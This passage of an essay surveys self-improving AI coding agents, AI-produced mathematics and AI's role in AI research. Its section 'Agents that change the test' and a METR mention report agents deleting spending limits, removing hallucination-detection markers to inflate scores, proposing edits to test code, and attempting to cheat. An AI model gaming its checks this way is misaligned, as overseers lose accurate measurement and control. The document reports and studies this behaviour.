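2. *Propose a feature.* The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and suggests one change to itself.
3. *Write the child.* The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. *Test the child.* The child tries ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the best agents try a further 140.
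5. *Store the child.* Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that people had confirmed were solvable. A separate run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Each run lasted 80 rounds, and the SWE-bench run took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and its best descendant solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

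The agents added tools to their own code for viewing particular lines of a file and replacing a short piece of text. They also added a step that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best. These ideas are sensible but unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately started with a very simple agent, so some of the gain probably came from catching up with tools that people had already built. The best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, but fell short of the best closed-source ones.

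Some of the apparent gain may also be luck, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to select an agent that was lucky as well as good. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. The SWE-bench result comes from 200 tasks and should be less noisy, but the search also used those scores to find its best agents.

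To test whether the agents had become better at improving agents, as recursive self-improvement requires, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent wrote every modification. The modified agents solved tasks but did not modify other agents. Scores in this version rose early and then tapered off, while the full system continued to improve. This suggests that getting better at coding also made the agents better at rewriting agents, at least over 80 rounds.

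They also tried removing the archive, so that each agent could only build on the latest working version. One bad edit then made later improvements harder. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them, a problem similar to the one the distance score caused in Lehman and Stanley's maze.

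The improvements still helped when Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, raising the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

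### Agents that change the test

An agent that edits its own code may also be able to edit whatever measures its performance. When Zelikman and colleagues put spending limits in the improver's prompt, later versions of the improver removed them, so the researchers had to put the limits in the description of the scoring function instead.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucinations, such as an agent falsely claiming to have run tests. Some agents kept hallucinating but got better scores by removing the markers used to detect hallucinations.

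The usual remedy is to prevent the agent from editing its evaluator. This is prudent, but it means the system can't improve one of the most important parts of the loop, and the agent can still exploit mistakes in the tests.

### Cheaper ways to choose what to keep

Running every new agent on a benchmark is expensive. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) puts the cost of some earlier SWE-bench experiments at $22,000 or more. Later systems mostly changed how the search decides which agents to develop further.

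The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and others introduced in 2025, rates an agent by its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the rating pools the results of an agent's whole family, so an agent with a mediocre score can get more attention if its descendants do well. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this rating would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the rating from the descendants it has already tested.

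The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). That result isn't fairly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% because the two systems used different language models. In a Polyglot comparison that used the same small open model in each system, the starting agent scored 20.0%, the Darwin version 27.1%, and the Huxley version 30.5%.

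Fu and colleagues added a judge to the search in their system, SIFT. The judge is a language model that reads the code of two agents and says which one looks better, without seeing the benchmark tasks. SIFT gives each agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i$, chosen to fit the judge's verdicts as well as possible under the rule

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

An agent with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 about 75% of the time. The search combines these strengths with benchmark scores, so it can build on a promising agent before its tests finish. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $6.

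With the small open model, SIFT scored 31.1% on Polyglot for $34 in under seven hours, using about a tenth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's processor time. With o3-mini it scored 35.1%, and three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But SIFT scored only 29.8% with o3-mini and no judge. The judge in the best run was a stronger model than o3-mini, so the system did not improve entirely on its own.

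In a search on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the judge also found a problem that the scores did not show. The highest-scoring agent's main new feature was switched off by default. That agent solved 19 of 50 tasks in the search but averaged 28.1% on the full benchmark, slightly worse than the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge's preferred agent solved 18 of the 50 tasks but averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark.

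During the Polyglot searches, the model that diagnosed failures sometimes proposed longer time limits or more retries in the testing code. Fu and colleagues rejected any patch that changed that code.

### Improvement without task scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes benchmark scores from the search. In its system, ELITE, an agent proposes seven changes to itself and writes each one into a separate copy of its code. It then reads the copies, works out which changes are compatible, and writes a new version that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the new version runs and can use its tools, but they don't measure how well it solves tasks.

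Ren and colleagues compared three systems, all using the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. The Darwin and Huxley versions were scored on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks during their searches. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | None | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
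| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

The two systems with access to scores improved a lot on the tasks they had practised but hardly at all on the other benchmarks. Their edits may have been too specific to those 60 tasks. ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks, even though it had no access to the scores, so the starting agent may have had weaknesses that especially affected its performance on those tasks.

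This is a partial exception to the rule that a search needs a reliable test. The language model had already learned enough about coding agents to judge changes by reading them. The basic checks were still necessary, because without them the average score on SWE-bench Pro fell to 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's. It is much harder to say whether a model could judge a design this way if it were unlike anything in its training data.

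Ren and colleagues also tried ELITE on an established scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5. The scaffold's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified, so the gains don't depend entirely on starting with a poor agent.

### Why the gains must shrink

In one ELITE run, the first accepted version raised the SWE-bench Pro score by 21.7 points. The next four accepted versions together added only 5.0 points, and two of them lowered the score.

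In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a short proof that gains like these must eventually shrink. Suppose a program's quality $V$ is always between 0 and 1, the first version is $z_0$, and round $t$ raises the quality by $\eta_t > 0$. The total can never exceed 1, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V(z_0).$$

An endless series of positive gains can add up to a finite total only if the gains approach zero. An agent that starts at 20% has 80 points left to gain, so it can make at most eight gains of ten points.

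If the set of edits a system can reach stays fixed, its best possible result may be a limit $B$ below 1, and the same argument applies with $B$ in place of 1. Rewriting the scaffold might raise $B$, though not above the ceiling that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume for a frozen model. For example, an agent might write a tool that runs one test in isolation, then use it to check patches it couldn't check before.

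The proof is correct, but a percentage score would level off even if the system kept improving at a steady rate by another measure, such as halving its errors with each new version. If the error rate fell from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, the score would rise by 20 points, then 10, then 5. An intelligence explosion needs continued growth in ability, and a test with a maximum score can't measure that for long.

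Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had an agent make up to four attempts at each of 55 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, and measured how much each later attempt raised the best score so far, averaged over all the tasks. The gains shrank with each attempt, from 15.6 to 6.8 to 2.9 points for Claude Sonnet and from 9.7 to 3.6 to 3.3 for the weaker Claude Haiku. But the agent stopped working on a task once it passed, so solved tasks counted as zero gain in later attempts, and the remaining tasks were harder. Both effects would make the average gain fall even if the agent had not reached any limit of its own.

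They also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, or saved set of changes, the amount of code changed fell over the session. On average, each commit changed about 0.77 times as much code as the one before. Human programmers also make large changes first and then polish them. In 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, the figure was about 0.86. The decline therefore doesn't by itself show that a system is running out of improvements.

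Neither set of data tests whether a self-rewritten scaffold raises the limit, because the agents were revising their answers to particular tasks and not their own scaffolds. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would test it. They would keep the model fixed and give it successively better scaffolds:

- one with no tools
- one that can run tests
- one that can also search the code
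- one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds

Every scaffold would get the same tasks and the same number of rounds, even if the agent passed a task early. The experiment would measure both the gain in each round and how many tasks the agent could solve at least once in many attempts. If agents with better scaffolds solved tasks that the others never could, the limit would have risen without any change to the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have not run this experiment.

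### Three explanations for a plateau

**The benchmark has a maximum score.** This is the easiest explanation to check, because researchers can count the remaining tasks or switch to harder ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine ended at 50% on tasks that people considered solvable, so it still had room to improve. ELITE's 85.6% left only eight or nine of the 60 tasks unsolved, so the maximum score probably limited its later gains.

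**The language model is frozen.** Researchers can test how much this limits a system by changing the model and keeping the scaffold. The evolved Darwin scaffold scored 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original scaffold did no better with the newer model than with the older one. STOP improved itself with GPT-4 but got worse with weaker models. The model therefore limits both what a scaffold can achieve and the system's ability to improve it. These comparisons don't show that any search found the best possible scaffold for its model.

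**A search may stall because the system lacks an idea that a person would have supplied.** To test this, researchers could run two copies of a stalled search with the same extra time and computing power, let a person add one idea to only one of them, and see which improved more. They could then repeat the test with a better language model in place of the person. None of these studies did this. Closed-source agents with elaborate human-designed techniques outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is some evidence that it was missing useful ideas, but this doesn't show that only people could have supplied them.

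The existing data therefore often show whether a benchmark is nearly exhausted, and they show that the choice of model matters. They don't show whether a frozen model or a missing human idea limits a system's improvement, because a better model might have thought of the same idea.

The development of these systems gives the creativity argument some support. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, search time fell from 43 hours to five because of methods that people invented. But Zhang and colleagues did not let their agents change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so the agents had no chance to find a better search procedure. Ren and colleagues mention a newer system, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making improvements is also editable.

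### Agents that train models

Changing the model's weights could remove the limit that comes from keeping them frozen. Zhang and colleagues suggested that an agent might rewrite the program that trains its own model, but left this for future work because training takes so much computing power. In current experiments, an agent usually trains a much smaller model instead.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could choose good training data. Each agent searched Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models, for material on mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. It selected examples, used them to train a model with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and looked at the results before choosing more data. After five rounds, the researchers tested the models on questions the agents had never seen.

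For each small model, the researchers took the version that scored highest on the agent's own tests. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, improving the models by an average of 2.3 percentage points on the unseen questions compared with before training. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol improved them by 0.6 points, while CheetahClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Flash made them 0.3 points worse. The largest relative gain was in medicine, where one model went from 23.7% to 38.5%. Part of that gain came from the model learning to end its answers with the letter of an option, so its medical knowledge improved by less than its score did.

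More rounds often did not help. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and small model, the version that scored best on the agent's own tests came before the final round. The agents also added fewer new datasets as they went on. Improving in one subject often lowered scores in another, and mathematics scores usually fell.

The scaffold made a large difference here too. Wang and colleagues had the same DeepSeek model train the same small model in three different scaffolds. The average gains were 4.3, 2.6 and 0.2 points, although they ran each combination only once. A system that improved its scaffold might therefore also get better at training models.

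A model can also produce its own training data. Zelikman and colleagues describe an earlier method, STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning for many problems, then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. This taught models to solve harder problems, but the method needs a way to tell which answers are correct. Frontis-MA1 also learned from its own output, using scores from running each program instead of known answers.

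In ParetoRSI-Gym, the model that ran the agent, Claude Opus 5, never changed. It trained small, much less capable models, and none of them took over the job of choosing data. The experiment therefore tests a skill that recursive self-improvement would need, but not the full process. That would require training a successor to the agent's own model and checking that the successor was better at training the next one. AI companies already use agents for parts of this work, though people still direct much of it.

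## Evidence on whether AI systems produce original ideas

The creativity argument assumes that machines cannot originate anything. This is hard to test in AI research, because a good idea and a lucky experiment can produce the same score. It is easier to test in mathematics, where other people can check a proof step by step and usually know whether anyone had solved the problem before.

People call at least three different things original in mathematics: solving a problem someone has posed, choosing a problem worth posing, and inventing a framework that lets people state new problems. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann invented a framework by turning questions about prime numbers into questions about where a certain function equals zero. He also chose a problem by conjecturing where those zeros lie, though he did not solve it.

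### False alarms in 2025

Sceptics have good reason to distrust announcements that AI has produced original ideas. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), the model had only searched the internet and reproduced existing solutions that others had overlooked.

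In November the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved another Erdős problem in six hours, and a computer had checked the proof. The proof was correct, but Aristotle had solved a much easier version of the problem than the one people thought was open. Erdős had described the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Terence Tao pointed out that without this condition, the answer follows from a known result.

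### The unit distance problem

A more impressive result came in May 2026. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. On a grid with spacing 1, a point has four neighbours at distance 1, but it has 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$. If the whole grid shrinks until $\sqrt{65}$ becomes 1, each point far from the edge has 16 partners instead of four. With larger numbers that have more such sums, Erdős got about

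$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements that avoid it. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems.

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Number theorists know many richer systems of this kind, which they classify partly by degree, the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one element. The Gaussian integers come from a system of degree 2. The natural way to generalize the grid is to pick one richer system and use larger and larger regions of it. The mathematician Will Sawin explains that, whichever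 system one picks, this only recovers Erdős's bound, so anyone who tried it would have had little reason to continue.

The model kept the size of the region fixed and let the degree grow. In a system of degree $2f$, this gives at most $b^f$ points and at least $\tfrac12 a^f$ pairs, where $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$ and $a$ is larger than $b$. The number of pairs is therefore at least

$$\tfrac12\, n^{\log a/\log b},$$

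and the exponent stays above 1 by the same amount however large $f$ becomes. If $b$ were 32 and $a$ were 64, it would be 1.2. The real exponent is much closer to 1. It exceeds 1 by about $6 \times 10^{-38}$ in a simplified version of the proof, and Sawin has since raised the excess to 0.014.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is well established. Nine mathematicians checked the argument, and *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, presents a simplified version with comments from each of them. *Erdos90*, by the GitHub user plby, presents a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

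Most of the counterexample's ingredients were old. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build suitable systems of unlimited degree, and had used them to construct codes. The new step was to apply them to points in a plane. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample himself and thought of letting the degree grow, but he found the idea frightening and made no progress.

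Melanie Matchett Wood is more sceptical. She believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. Nobody did, because there was no particular reason to try. She adds that one success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. Her first point is probably right, but it doesn't do much to support the argument that human creativity is a limit. That argument holds only if people alone could have had the idea, and her point is that they could have had it too.

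### How long a hint would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. (He doesn't say that this is what happened.)

Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hint is $k$ bits long and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly $2^k + t$. As in Levin's search, each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities that a solver without the hint might have to try. For the unit distance problem, he suggests that the first two hints would be "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". A third, more specific hint would be to use systems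 of increasing degree. He guesses that the hints are fairly short in total, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem would need a much longer hint.

If people are better than machines at finding proofs that need long hints, that would be a real creative advantage, though one of degree. Gowers admits he is speculating, and he doesn't expect the advantage to last. He bets that AI systems will soon solve many problems that people can't easily dismiss as having been easier than expected.

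### How often the models succeed

OpenAI chose which result to announce in May, so that result is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a fairer trial. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 that he considered difficult and important from the 652 still unsolved. Each of five models made one attempt at each problem, with no internet access and a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

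Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets, outside the rules of the benchmark. This brought its total to five solved problems and cost over $220,000. Astra solved two of the five on every attempt (six attempts for one, four for the other). On the remaining three, it succeeded in four of ten attempts. All 172 of its attempts on other problems failed.

Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, so the models could not have memorized one. The repeated successes also count against the objection that machines find good ideas only by chance. But they cover very few problems, and some correct ideas may have been missed because the models had to write everything in Lean. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

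Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 problems had been solved by 29 October. Its list is open to solutions from humans or machines, but many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed solutions to 372, or about 9%. OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve. The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning with the models OpenAI sells to the public.

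OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating this as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Some of the most striking claims were exceptions to this one-prompt procedure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two, a partial result towards Riemann's conjecture and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

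It is too early to say how much of the mathematics uses new methods, since many papers run to over 100 pages and OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only ten of the problems. The results have also not been fully checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

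The results without a Lean version or an expert check therefore remain unverified. Even a Lean proof needs a mathematician to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and the Harmonic announcement went wrong at this step. But even if only the formalized results are correct, they solve roughly 150 problems.

A model might also get an idea from somebody who never published it. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a well-known problem about fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working with an Anthropic researcher then suggested the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies this. Outsiders can't settle a dispute like this without knowing what the model learned from.

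### The Riemann hypothesis

Riemann's zeta function equals zero at the negative even whole numbers, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly one half. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he developed with Claude, which consists of about 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main mathematical library, certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. The two groups ran several independent proof checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This independently confirms the original hypothesis, but the joint certificate does not cover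 a more general version that Alpöge also claims.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof that he himself did not fully understand, *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports. (Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof the same day, after nearly 12 years of work without AI.)

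This was a collaboration, so it is less clear evidence than the unit distance result of what a model can originate by itself. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one idea that he credits to Claude, which was how long to make the argument's chain of theta lifts. Theta lifts turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. It is hard to say how original the idea was until somebody explains the whole proof. Alpöge's account is the main evidence of who thought of what, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

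### Research ideas judged blind

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford tested AI on a task closer to choosing a problem. They asked 49 language-model researchers to propose one project each on one of seven broad topics. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed projects on the same topics. The team put all the proposals into the same format and style, and 79 researchers then scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones came from the program.

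The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility. The experts may not have been at their best, since most thought of their idea on the spot and rated it as about average for them. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the team split them in half, the two halves agreed on which ideas ranked highly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

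In 2025 Si, Hashimoto and Yang published a follow-up in which 43 researchers carried out the projects. Each researcher received a randomly assigned idea, spent over 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. The model had produced 24 of the ideas and experts had produced 19. Other researchers then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

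So part of the apparent originality in the first study came from proposals that sounded better than they were. The second study was small, though, and it doesn't show that the experts' ideas were much better. Both studies used a model from 2024, so they are poor evidence about the systems of 2026. They are better evidence that an expert's opinion is a weak test of an idea that nobody has carried out yet.

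### Many copies, similar ideas

The Stanford program also produced mostly near-duplicates. Of the roughly 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic, only around 200 were distinct. After the first few hundred attempts, extra computing produced very few new ideas.

Different models also tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Nearly all of the metaphors compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver. This is probably largely because different companies train their models on much the same text and then put them through similar further training.

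Similarity among a model's outputs matters for a search that relies on the model for variation. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of containing the right idea. A hundred independent attempts would find it about 63% of the time, but a hundred copies of one attempt would still have a 1% chance. Such similarity gives some support to Deutsch's argument that copies of one AGI would have the same ideas.

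People also have ideas similar to each other's. For nearly 80 years, most people who worked on the unit distance problem seem to have tried to prove a conjecture that was false, and Gowers says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample. A model's ideas can be similar to each other and still differ from those of the people working on a problem.

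### Choosing problems and inventing frameworks

In all four mathematical cases, a person had stated the problem long before the model began. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the unit distance result that "People choose the problems that matter". Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians who checked that result, said that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results had come from running through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

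These cases don't show whether models can choose good problems, because nobody asked them to. One possible test would be to mix problems posed by a model with problems posed by mathematicians and see years later which ones people had found worth working on. The Stanford studies are a small step in this direction, but the researchers set the topics.

There is even less evidence of new frameworks. Bloom observes that the unit distance disproof introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. In September 2026, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. The Riemann proof may contain a new framework, but people will have to understand the proof before they can tell. Gowers, who has followed the field closely, guesses that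 AI will soon also be good at building theories and asking interesting questions, but there is little evidence for this so far.

The distinction between solving problems and choosing them is not sharp, however, because anyone who solves a hard problem has to pose smaller ones along the way. Nobody told the model to connect points in a plane with number theory. Partway through its reasoning it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look", and pursued a question that was not in the prompt. A model that can do this has at least some of the ability needed to choose problems, though it has not shown that it can identify which large problems are worth working on.

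## How much of AI research people still direct

AI companies also have to choose which problems to work on. They can test only a few changes on their largest models, so they have to choose those too. If a person must always make these choices, AI systems can't improve themselves without people, however much of the other work they take over.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which measure their own work and have commercial reasons to seem advanced. The main outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026, but Anthropic could censor what METR published.

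### What the agents work on

Epoch AI divides the work of developing a frontier model into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw easy examples before hard ones. She decides the idea is worth testing, designs a way to measure how hard an example is, and builds software to sort the training data by difficulty. She then runs the training of two small models, one on sorted data and one on unsorted data, analyzes the difference, and tells her colleagues. Somebody then has to decide whether to try the idea on a larger model.

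OpenAI used these phases to classify the text that its coding agents produced for its research staff. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, shows that this output grew in every phase between January and August. Agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January, and by August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

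High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, but this is limited evidence of human control. A decision such as "Train the larger model on sorted data" takes seven words, while the code to carry it out might take thousands, so planning would be a small part of the agents' output even if they made every decision. OpenAI provides more informative evidence by stating directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

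In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to choose its own tasks.

### How often the agents succeed

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed in November. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rates varied a lot with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others that TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI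 уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) took from the report. All the figures are self-reported.

| Work | Breadth | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Particular task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Particular task | 72% |
| Communication | Whole category | 69% |
| Analysis | Whole category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Whole category | 43% |
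| Launching training runs | Particular task | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | Particular task | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models for users | Particular task | 25% |

These figures only loosely fit the creativity argument, which predicts that agents will do well at routine work and badly at work that needs original ideas. Launching a training run takes hardly more creativity than analysing one, but the agents were much worse at launching them. Many of their failures are evidently engineering failures, and people still do some of the work simply because the software is unreliable.

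OpenAI acknowledges that the increase since March may have come from better agents or from a change in which tasks researchers gave them. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from a fifth of the total to half, the overall success rate rises from 24% to 45% without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would make the increase understate any improvement in the agents.

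A success rate near one half also leaves a lot of checking to do. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If 100 tasks would each take a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, then at a 23% success rate people spend 50 hours checking and 231 hours redoing the failures. That saves only 6% of the original 300 hours. At a 46% success rate, they save 29%. Doubling the success rate can therefore multiply the time saved almost fivefold, because the checking time stays the same.

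The September report found that even among the agent's successful tasks of four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in over half during the previous six months.

Agents do much better on benchmarks than in actual work at OpenAI. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if it counted the model's many attempts to cheat as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Even the lower figure far exceeds what OpenAI's researchers saw in October with newer agents, which failed at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks.

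In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that this gap is growing. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them, while real research is messier. AlphaEvolve is limited to clear-cut tasks for the same reason. However, Naam's argument is about how much agents can do reliably, and OpenAI's success rates still rose considerably in seven months.

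### Who had the ideas for GPT-6

For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models had come from. One was GPT-6 Astra, released in September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who worked on its pretraining, the long first stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. AI models had helped implement those ideas.

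GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and this time some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

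OpenAI published these accounts itself, and the researchers were judging their own contributions. People often misremember who thought of something first, though OpenAI may still have the conversations with Codex that would let somebody check. A count of ideas also doesn't show how much each one improved the model. Still, the researchers had an obvious motive to keep the credit, so the fact that they gave Codex some of it is some evidence that it contributed.

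If the researchers are right, people probably still supply most of the ideas for better AI, but AI agents already supply some. The researchers also thought they were still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some said the agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before scaling anything up. One pretraining researcher agreed that people are better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

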